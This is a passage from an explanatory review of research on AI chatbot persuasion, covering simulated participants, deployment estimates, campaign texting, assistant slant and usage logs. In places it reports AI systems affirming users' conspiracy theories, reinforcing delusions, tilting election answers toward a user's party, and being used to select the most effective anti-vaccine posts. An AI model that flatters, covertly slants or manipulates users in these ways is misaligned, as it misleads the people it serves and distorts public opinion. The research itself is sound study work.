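The predictions about confidence held, but the prediction about discovery held only in part, because people who saw fitting sets didn't find the rule significantly less often than people who saw contradicting ones (p = 0.143). People who saw random sets found it much more often than either of these groups. More of them left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sets), but dropout can't explain their higher discovery rate, which would still have been about 25% if everyone who left had failed to find the rule.

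This supports the mechanism in a setting where nobody had a stake in the answer and the chatbot showed only two new sets. But it is a weak test of the mathematics, because almost any theory of learning predicts that people become surer when examples fit their guess and less sure when examples contradict it.

The spiral model makes more precise predictions that researchers could test without risk. They could tell participants that an urn holds either 60% red balls or 60% blue ones and ask them each round which they think it is. A chatbot would then draw two balls and show the one that better fits their answer. The model gives the exact confidence a naive user should have after every ball. If people multiplied their odds by 1.2 per ball rather than the model's 1.5, they would need 26 surplus balls of the wrong colour to become 99% sure of a falsehood, compared with 12 in the model, so the model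 would overstate how quickly people spiral. If they discounted the chatbot's choices once they noticed the pattern, the model of a naive user would not describe them at all.

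## Replacing human participants with language models

Unlike the users in those mathematical models, who follow a formula, a language model can hold a conversation. Researchers can tell it to answer as a 58-year-old nurse who mildly opposes the tram, let the tram chatbot argue with it, and then ask it for a new rating. Simulated participants cost little, answer within seconds and can't come to harm, so researchers can use them to try more prompts than they could afford to test on people, or to simulate months of conversation with a chatbot that reinforces delusions.

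### How a simulated experiment works

A typical simulation has four steps.

1. Write a persona. This is usually a list of traits such as age, education, party and personality scores, but it can also be the transcript of a long interview.
2. Set the initial belief. The researchers either supply a real person's rating or have the model make one up from the persona.
3. Present the treatment, which may be a text or a whole conversation. The same persona can also go through the control condition, which no human can do with a fresh mind.
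4. Ask for a new rating.

Some researchers have a language model play the part of each participant in an experiment, then calculate the treatment effect as they would for real people. Others ask the model to forecast the effect from a description of the experiment.

Researchers can use a simulation to predict the average effect, one person's response or the course of a conversation. If the tram chatbot raises support by 7 points on average, a simulator that raises everyone's support by exactly 7 points gets the average right, but it is wrong about most individuals if a few people moved a lot and the rest not at all. A simulator could also get everyone's final rating right but have them change their minds at the wrong point in the conversation, which would mislead anyone studying which argument worked.

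### Predicting average effects

The best-known success is a study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments, along with profiles of invented participants, and calculated effects from its simulated answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

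Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters overestimated effects too, and GPT-4 was much less accurate on a second set of 15 large studies.

Simulations seem to be worse at predicting how an effect varies than at predicting the effect itself. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. *The AI interviewer* cites a version of the paper with 154 experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. An interaction is when an effect depends on something else, such as when a warning works on Democrats but not on Republicans.

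The most convincing recent evidence comes from direct forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large each effect would be. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.082 and 0.122 for always guessing the average effect of the other papers. A line fitted to its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so the forecasts showed no sign of the doubling found with GPT-4.

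If attitudes to the tram have a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the experiments with expert persuaders, an error of 0.098 standard deviations is 2.7 points. That is small enough to distinguish a 12-point effect from no effect, but too large to choose between two prompts whose effects differ by 1 or 2 points. Vivalt's studies concern economic programmes, so the errors could be larger or smaller for experiments with chatbots.

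#### Realistic answers with the wrong effect

Researchers often can't check a simulated effect because no human experiment exists yet, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. This can mislead them. Suppose a real tram experiment ends with ratings of 51 in the control group and 58 in the treated group. One simulation gives 52 and 54, and another gives 61 and 68. The first simulation's ratings are closer to the real ones, but it shows an effect of 2 points instead of 7. The second shows the correct 7-point effect, even though its ratings are 10 points too high in both groups.

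Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original experiment tested 11 ways to change people's climate beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to act. Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant, and compared the models with two ordinary regressions. Errors in the table are in points on a 0–100 scale.

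| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, standard prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models shown answers from similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | Worse than the standard prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models told to reason from values, beliefs and norms | Mixed | 5.4 to 5.8 |

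The prompt with examples from similar people produced the most realistic answers, so a researcher choosing a prompt by realism would have picked it. But with that prompt, Claude's error in estimating the effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to the kind of human data that doesn't exist before a first experiment. All three language models were also small and fairly old.

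Action was the hardest outcome to predict. The simulated participants acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real ones. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers with the standard prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. Anyone using such a simulator to choose a prompt for the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would probably have chosen the wrong one, because the prompts that changed the most minds there didn't collect the most signatures.

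Training on human data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They report that, on studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. But this too measures realism, so it doesn't show that the predicted effects improved as much.

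### Predicting individual people

Simulations of individuals have succeeded mainly at reproducing opinions that people already hold. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used each interview to build a simulation of that person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, these simulations reproduced the participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched 68%. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which such "digital twins" didn't yet reproduce the views of the people they copied.

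In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how a person's opinion will change. In the study, 391 British participants rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-step scale, read three Reddit comments on each and rated the statements again. To simulate each participant, six models received the same comments and the participant's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial rating.

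With the real initial ratings, five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final rating, but this was a limited success because errors on different topics and sets of comments partly cancelled out. The average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 steps. GPT-5-Mini had almost no overall bias (0.01 steps) but the second-largest individual error (0.82). All six models got the distribution of final ratings wrong. Real people often kept their opinion and sometimes changed it a lot, while simulated people changed theirs more often but by less. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to the participants' own.

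When the models had to make up the initial ratings, all six got both the initial and the final ratings wrong. Demographics and personality scores could not replace a real initial rating, and leaving them out made no consistent difference. This is a problem for simulations of social networks, which often start from invented opinions and run for many rounds. Pohl and colleagues tested only one round, but they expect errors to build up because each round starts from the previous round's simulated beliefs.

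*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 open models to simulate 341 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and then rated the statements again. The models generated their own initial beliefs, and even the best model's beliefs correlated with the real ones at only 0.31. Models trained to reason before answering agreed with the statements less than people did. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have answered from their own knowledge instead of predicting what the person would believe.

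Eleven of the twelve models also followed the group more closely than people did, eight of them significantly. A peer pressure experiment using these models would probably overstate conformity. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that closed commercial models or richer personas might do better, but among the models they tested, larger ones weren't consistently more accurate.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the replies had worked.

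The models knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts, and it isn't clear how much better a human stranger could do with the same information. The effect of the prompt's wording is a clearer flaw. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6% of all judgments and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0%. When it was asked to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, the two rates nearly reversed, to 8.6% and 38.2%. A researcher could therefore make simulated people easier or harder to persuade just by rewording the prompt.

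### Tracing belief through a conversation

For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected the human data needed to check a simulated conversation step by step. Americans rated a claim, such as that social media make people stupid, and then talked to GPT-5, which argued against their view. They rated the claim again after each of GPT-5's messages.

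The researchers grouped 84 of these conversations by how people's beliefs changed along the way. In 44 of them, beliefs barely moved (0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). In the other 40, they moved by 0.44 on average, shifting a lot early on and then going partway back. The average over all 84 is about 0.23, which describes neither group well. However, the sorting method always produces groups, and the researchers say these two mostly reflect how far beliefs moved overall.

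They then built a simulator around a Bayes net, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. Suppose a simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that the tram would cut traffic. They would support it with a probability of 80% if it did and 30% if it didn't, so their support is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50.

If the chatbot cites a traffic study that raises the 40% to 60%, support rises to 0.60.

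The real simulator has about three or four supporting beliefs per claim and repeats three steps after every message.

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It records which belief each one concerns, in which direction and how strongly it points, and whether it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula adjusts the probabilities. Each simulated person is susceptible to one kind of appeal, which counts for more.
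3. A language model writes the person's reply, based on the new probabilities.

The researchers compared this simulator with an unstructured one, which was simply a language model told to play the person, and with a language model whose prompt described the network.

| Measure | Bayes net | Unstructured | Network in prompt | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
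| Error in predicting a person's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only asserts its view | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |
| Rank of bare assertion among six persuaders | 6th | 2nd | 1st | – |

The main results are the human-likeness scores, which another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned after reading the conversations and belief ratings. The scores show that the Bayes net's conversations looked plausible to GPT-5.4. They can't measure accuracy, since the simulator scored slightly higher than real people.

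The second row tests accuracy more directly, and the simulators scored nearly the same on it. The researchers started each simulator from a real person's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of a person who started from similar beliefs. The "real people" column uses another human as the predictor. All three simulators predicted more accurately than that human, probably because they gave typical answers while each person has quirks. The comparison used one claim and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

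The last two rows support the Bayes net more strongly. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or false) moved both of the other simulators more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation, repetition moved the unstructured simulator by 0.89, while GPT-5 moved it by 0.003. Most real people would presumably want a reason, though only a human experiment with the same persuader could confirm that.

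The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. In a comparison with five leading models, bare assertion came first against one simulator and last against another. A company that trained or safety-tested a chatbot on the wrong simulator could therefore study tactics that don't work on people and miss the ones that do.

### Whether the models already knew the results

A model trained on a study's results can reproduce them without simulating the participants. This leakage makes predictions look better than they are, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. For example, the models predicted the r/ChangeMyView threads badly even though the threads had been public since at least 2016.

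Some of the successes are more open to doubt than others because the models may already have seen the experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on roughly 300 published field experiments, in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time and did worse on studies about gender or those done outside the West. The experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated came from leading journals, so models could have read about many of them in training. In the study by Kolluri and colleagues, the "unseen" experiments were left out only of the extra training, so the original model may have encountered them.

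Leakage is a less likely explanation for the *Nature* result, because in the earlier version of that study the correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

Vivalt was especially careful to exclude findings that the models could have seen in training. She searched the web for the date on which each study's findings first became public, kept only those that appeared after a model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access. She also had the models flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final sample but did flag some in papers she had excluded because their findings were public earlier, so the date search was useful. Some leakage is still possible because the training dates come from the companies. Vivalt therefore checked how much the results depended on the papers that the models had forecast best.

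The cleanest test of whether a language model can replace human participants is to record its predictions before anyone has answered. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports one such success, but the model predicted average answers to a questionnaire, not changes of mind.

Leakage may get worse if simulated findings enter the literature. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted by taz, fears a degenerative process in which synthetic results feed the next generation of synthetic data.

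### How to validate a simulator

A simulator needs testing on the kind of prediction it will be used for. The numbers below are only examples.

1. Set an error limit before making any comparison. A team that wants to choose between tram prompts whose effects differ by about 3 points might accept a typical error of 1.5 points per effect.

2. Hold out human experiments that are finished but unpublished and that resemble the planned one. Choose the model and prompt on other experiments, by how well they predict effects instead of how realistic the answers look. Remove AI-written answers from the human data, because a language model may match those too easily.

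3. Compare effect sizes, allowing for chance in the human results. Vivalt did this by subtracting the squared standard error of each human estimate from the squared error of the forecast. If the average squared error is 8 and the human estimates have a standard error of 2 points, 8 − 2² = 4 remains. The simulator's typical error is then √4 = 2 points, which is over the limit.

4. Compare the simulator with simple baselines. For an average effect, the baseline could be the mean of earlier experiments. For individuals, it could be the assumption that nobody changes their mind, which is hard to beat when most people don't.

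5. Check the spread and the subgroups. The simulator should reproduce how many people don't move at all, how far the others move, and whether the effect differs between, say, Democrats and Republicans. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. It also helps to include a treatment that shouldn't work, such as bare assertion.

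6. Confirm the result with people. The human experiment should include some treatments that the simulator rated poorly, because otherwise nobody will find out what it missed. Repeat the validation when the model changes.

### Uses that survive partial failure

Simulated people don't have to be very accurate for some uses. Researchers can use them to test whether the survey software works and whether the tram chatbot follows its instructions. They can also use them to study how an assistant responds to a user with delusions. There they are measuring the assistant, so the simulated user has to write realistic messages but doesn't have to change its beliefs as a person would.

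Simulations can also help researchers choose which treatments to test on people. A simulator that doubles every effect can still rank treatments correctly, although the bare-assertion results show that the ranking must be checked separately. In the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The same ability can also be used for harm. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination, and warns that a model that refuses to write such messages might still help someone choose among them.

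Planning a sample size from simulated effects is riskier. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 3-point effect takes 492 people per arm. If a simulator predicts 6 points instead, researchers would recruit only 123 per arm and would probably miss the real effect.

A safer approach is to add a language model's predictions to a human experiment, so that the treatment effect is still estimated from people's responses. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several statistical methods for doing this. In a simple version, the model predicts each participant's final rating from information collected before random assignment, and the researchers adjust for this prediction as they would for an earlier rating. Because assignment is random, even poor predictions don't favour either group, and good ones make the estimate more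 precise. If the predictions correlate at 0.3 with the variation that the earlier rating leaves unexplained, the standard error falls by only about 5%.

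## Estimating effects in real deployment

Researchers who pay people to talk to a chatbot learn how the conversation changes those people. A campaign or a regulator usually wants to know how much a whole population would change, including the many people who would never have the conversation. A rough estimate is

average effect on the population = share reached × take-up × effect in conversation × share remaining.

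Suppose the tram's supporters text half the city, 2% of those people reply and talk to the chatbot, the conversation moves them by 7 points, and 30% of that remains on the day of the vote. Average support in the city then rises by

0.5 × 0.02 × 7 × 0.3 = 0.021 points.

An ordinary survey experiment measures only the immediate effect of a conversation, and one with a follow-up also measures how much of that effect remains. Neither measures reach or take-up outside the study, because the researchers recruit and pay their participants.

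Competing messages can reduce the estimate in two ways. If the tram's opponents run a chatbot too, the net effect is the difference between the two campaigns' effects. The conversation may also replace another form of persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that nobody can estimate the net impact on society without knowing how often this happens. In its experiments, the AI moved attitudes about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but only about 6 points more than professional canvassers did. A campaign that replaces its canvassers with chatbots would therefore gain about 6 points per conversation.

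### A worked example from campaign texting

Some American campaigns used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that his firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts.

Nobody has published the effect of these conversations, so it has to be assumed. In the American election experiment, a chatbot moved supporters of the opposing candidate by up to 4 points. About one third of the effect remained after a month, as David Rand told AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. With these two figures, the average effect per text is

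0.0117 × 4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.016 points.

If the 4 points were percentage points of votes, the 35,000 conversations would change about 470 votes. Those votes could decide one very close local race but would hardly matter if they were spread over many campaigns.

The estimate depends on several assumptions.

- Texts are not people. If each voter received three texts, the firm reached a million people, and the effect per person is 0.047 points. The total effect stays the same.
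- People who reply are not typical. If most of them already support the candidate, the conversation can't win them over. If most are undecided and curious, it may move them by more than 4 points. The formula needs the effect on the people who reply, which a survey of paid volunteers doesn't provide.
- The conversations may differ from those in the experiment, where the median length was about six minutes. Santalucia says 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, though someone who texts between other tasks may not pay attention for an hour. Some campaigns also use the chatbot mainly to find out what voters care about.
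- The timing may differ. If the firm texts people the day before they vote, much more than a third of the effect may remain.

If the effect is 1 point and a third of it remains at the vote, the result is 0.004 points per text. If the effect is 10 points, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, and all of it lasts until the vote, the result is 0.12 points. The plausible range therefore spans a factor of about 30, even with take-up held fixed.

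The share of people who engage with a chatbot may be the most reliable figure from real deployment. Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and his campaign told CBS News that about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. The campaign has an interest in the technology, but the share is low enough that it seems unlikely to be greatly exaggerated.

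Researchers can also work backwards from a change in a population to the effect on the people exposed. Economists call this effect a persuasion rate, and calculate it by dividing the change by the share of people exposed and by the share who weren't already doing what the message asked for. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, calculates a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have heard it, and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. As in the texting example, uncertainty about exposure matters more than the precision of the estimated effect.

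### The cost of getting people to talk

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, May 2025) builds on the political scientist John Zaller's point that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most chatbot experiments test only acceptance, so the researchers also tried to measure the cost of getting people to receive the message.

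Two experiments on acceptance compared chatbots with other ways of persuading people. The first used a video of a teacher and the second used real campaign advertisements. Chatbots did no better than either. In the first experiment, chatbots and the video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

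The researchers required participants to watch the video and told them to pay attention. To adjust for this, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because earlier studies of real campaigns had found very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This reduced the estimated lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05 points.

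For the chatbots, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk, with or without a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific. They then assumed that 100% of the experimental effect would remain. The last column of the table shows the results if both methods instead keep 14% of the effect, the experts' median.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded person, as published | Cost if 14% of the effect survives |
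|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The published finding that chatbots are cheaper depends entirely on discounting the two effects unequally. If both are discounted equally, the advertisement is 48 to 74 times cheaper. At these prices, even chatbots that keep their whole effect are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of theirs, and the median expert expected advertisements to keep seven times that.

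An equal discount is probably unfair to chatbots, though, because someone who chooses to type replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Nobody asked the 12 experts about chatbots, so we can't use their answers to estimate how much smaller the chatbot discount should be. The researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific, which suggests that some discount is needed. They acknowledge that they may therefore have overstated the effect of chatbots. The paper also counts the "persuaded" people, who had changed their view of a policy, as votes, which adds another untested step.

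The experiment on recruitment is more informative than the cost comparison. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Take-up was about 1%, similar to the reply rate for campaign texts. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. They concluded that chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time but that this could change as more people used them.

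Texting has since made it easier to reach many people, though not necessarily at a lower cost per conversation. The firm in the CBS report had 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts. If each text cost 3 cents (an invented price), each conversation would cost about $2.57, close to the price on Prolific.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Three of the same researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), made the comparison again with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in two experiments. This time the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements.

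| Issue | Chatbots | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 percentage points | 13.5 percentage points |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 percentage points | 5.9 percentage points |

The immigration result is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the advertisement. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they used a result of 9.7 points from the 2025 experiments instead. They reduced it to 5.9 by reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, a surprisingly large reduction given that the two samples differed only slightly. The chatbots' lead is 7.7 points over the reweighted figure but 3.9 over the original.

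These results come from the four oldest of the seven models. The second experiment tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5), but did not include an advertisement. In both experiments, the Claude model was the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. This may be right, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation as those in the 2025 experiments (614 words compared with 258 to 281) and had different prompts. The researchers measured attitudes only immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear whether the chatbots' lead over advertisements lasts.

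The chatbots' advantage over advertisements also depends on which advertisement is used. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that the conversations in one study were roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential elections. That comparison used advertisements from earlier experiments with other participants. In the randomised comparison on immigration, the ratio was 1.5. Being 1.5 or even 4 times as persuasive per person is a small advantage next to the difference in the cost of reaching people, so the newer results don't overturn the earlier conclusion about campaigns that have to recruit their audience.

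### Whether exposure limits the influence

Researchers disagree about how well these results apply to politics outside the experiments. Some think attention is too scarce for chatbots to change public opinion much. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Doubling the persuasiveness of a chatbot that 1% of people talk to has the same effect as getting another 1% to talk to it.

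*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, predicts that most people will keep following little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do. This fits Kalla's field experiment, in which eight weeks of stealth persuasion had little effect on the average participant.

People may also avoid chatbots that campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain a description of a planned campaign contact. They varied whether a person or an AI would make the contact and whether it was meant to inform or to persuade. Participants found AI contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, trusted the organisation behind it less, and said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign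 in future. But AI contact did not consistently reduce their willingness to take part in the conversation, which is the outcome closest to take-up. Because participants were reacting to a description, the results can't show how many would have answered a real text.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, said that the effect of one short conversation probably understates the risk, because real exposure is continuous and cumulative. In the same article, Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo said that real effects could differ from those in experiments because, among other reasons, participants volunteered and were paid, and their actual votes weren't measured.

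The case for larger effects rests mainly on assistants that people already use, because a company that owns one can reach people without sending texts or buying advertisements. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, 36% asked for help in choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). The participants were regular users taking part in a study, so the share among all voters must be much lower. The newspaper also cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information.

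Even 8% is about 21 million people, roughly 600 times the number of conversations the texting firm had. If an assistant's slant moved each of them by less than 0.01 points, the total would match the immediate effect of the firm's conversations at 4 points each. This is why Rand warned that AI companies could change minds if they "put a thumb on the scale" (quoted in Wilkins, *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*).

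But his experiments tested chatbots that openly argued for a candidate, so they don't show how far an assistant could slant ordinary answers before users noticed or went elsewhere. An election's margin changes with the average shift, so a tiny average shift matters less than a large total suggests. If only 8% of adults ask about the election, the assistant would have to move those who ask by 12.5 points to move the average of all adults by 1 point.

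Repeated conversations could make up some of the difference. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers who study partisan media have generally accepted that the effects of a single exposure fade but the effects of repeated exposures add up. Experiments with a single conversation can't show whether this is also true of AI assistants.

The two camps agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI and can build their preferred account of events into it. Such a government has the same advantage as a company that owns a popular assistant. The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker for whoever controls a system with hundreds of millions of users than for a campaign that has to find an audience.

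#### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A field experiment could test both claims by randomising whether and how often people encounter a slant. An assistant might slant none, a tenth or all of its relevant answers on several issues over several months, while the software records every exposure. If effects add up, opinions should drift further apart each month, and most in the group whose relevant answers are all slanted. If low exposure limits the effect, the average effect should stay close to zero because few people ask about politics, even if those who do are persuaded.

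Detecting an average effect of 0.3 points would take about 49,000 people per arm, under the sample-size assumptions used earlier (a standard deviation of 28 points and a correlation of 0.8). Only a company with an established product could easily run such a trial, and secretly slanting the assistant's answers would raise serious consent problems. A less troubling version would randomly give some consenting users a more balanced assistant than the default, then measure whether their opinions diverge from those of other users.

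Researchers could also encourage a randomly chosen group of people to consult the assistant before an election, without changing the assistant itself. If the encouragement raised use enough, comparing everyone who received it with everyone who didn't would show the effect of ordinary use. Surveys could then record what people would have read or watched instead of using the assistant.

### Test systems and everyday products

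Most experiments and audits test a model through an API, an interface that lets a program send it questions directly, rather than through the product people use. This makes it easy to repeat thousands of questions under the same conditions. But products such as ChatGPT add their own instructions, search tools and a memory of earlier conversations, any of which can change an answer.

Companies and researchers already disagree about whether results from an API match those from the website. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbot answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that Claude was wrong about one time in three. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used the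 API. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the website in a separate internal study and found similar results. Publishing that comparison, with the same questions asked on the same day, would let outsiders judge who is right.

Princeton CITP sent questions through people's own accounts instead of the API. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, it ran an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question with memory on and off, with the same repeats as in the group's post-election audit, described earlier. The questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models then rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory.

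An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers in the same setting did. The effect was twice as large for local election news (0.24). Answers with memory were also 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's party than answers without it (p < 0.05). They were at least a point closer 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

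The post-election audit estimated a shift of 0.08 towards the user's party (p = 0.07). This is nearly the same as the earlier estimate, but only the earlier one meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both analyses are preliminary. If the shift is real, Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions, so the average opinion of a divided country would barely change, but the gap between them could widen.

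The audit measures only part of the difference between test systems and products, because both of its conditions used the product. Even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location. Asking the same questions through the API as well would show how much the product's other features matter.

The pre-election audit also used the researchers' questions instead of the users' own, which can greatly affect the results. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in that audit. In the Yale study, where people could talk to the chatbot as they normally would, it recommended one in 79% of the relevant conversations after users had shared their political views, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The studies differed in other ways, but an audit that asks each question only once would miss any advice that emerges over several turns.

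Results can also fail to carry over from one model to another. In the large British experiments, a prompt that told chatbots to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. When Chen and colleagues used the same prompt with GPT-4.1, it lowered the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4, it made almost no difference (18.5 points without it and 19.2 with it). A company or regulator that wants to know how persuasive a product is therefore has to test that product and retest it when the model changes.

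### What usage logs add

Usage logs can provide information that survey experiments leave out. They show how many people raise a subject, how long they talk about it and what the assistant tells them. In a trial like Kalla's, for example, they could show what share of people discussed the policy.

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, which suggests that experiments confined to politics miss much of the risk.

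The logs also contained behaviour that no ethics committee would let researchers provoke. In conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had said were true.

But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they couldn't follow a person over time. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This could mean that users like being told what to do, or that the advice helped them. Users also gave these ratings on the spot, so the ratings don't reflect any regret they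 felt later.

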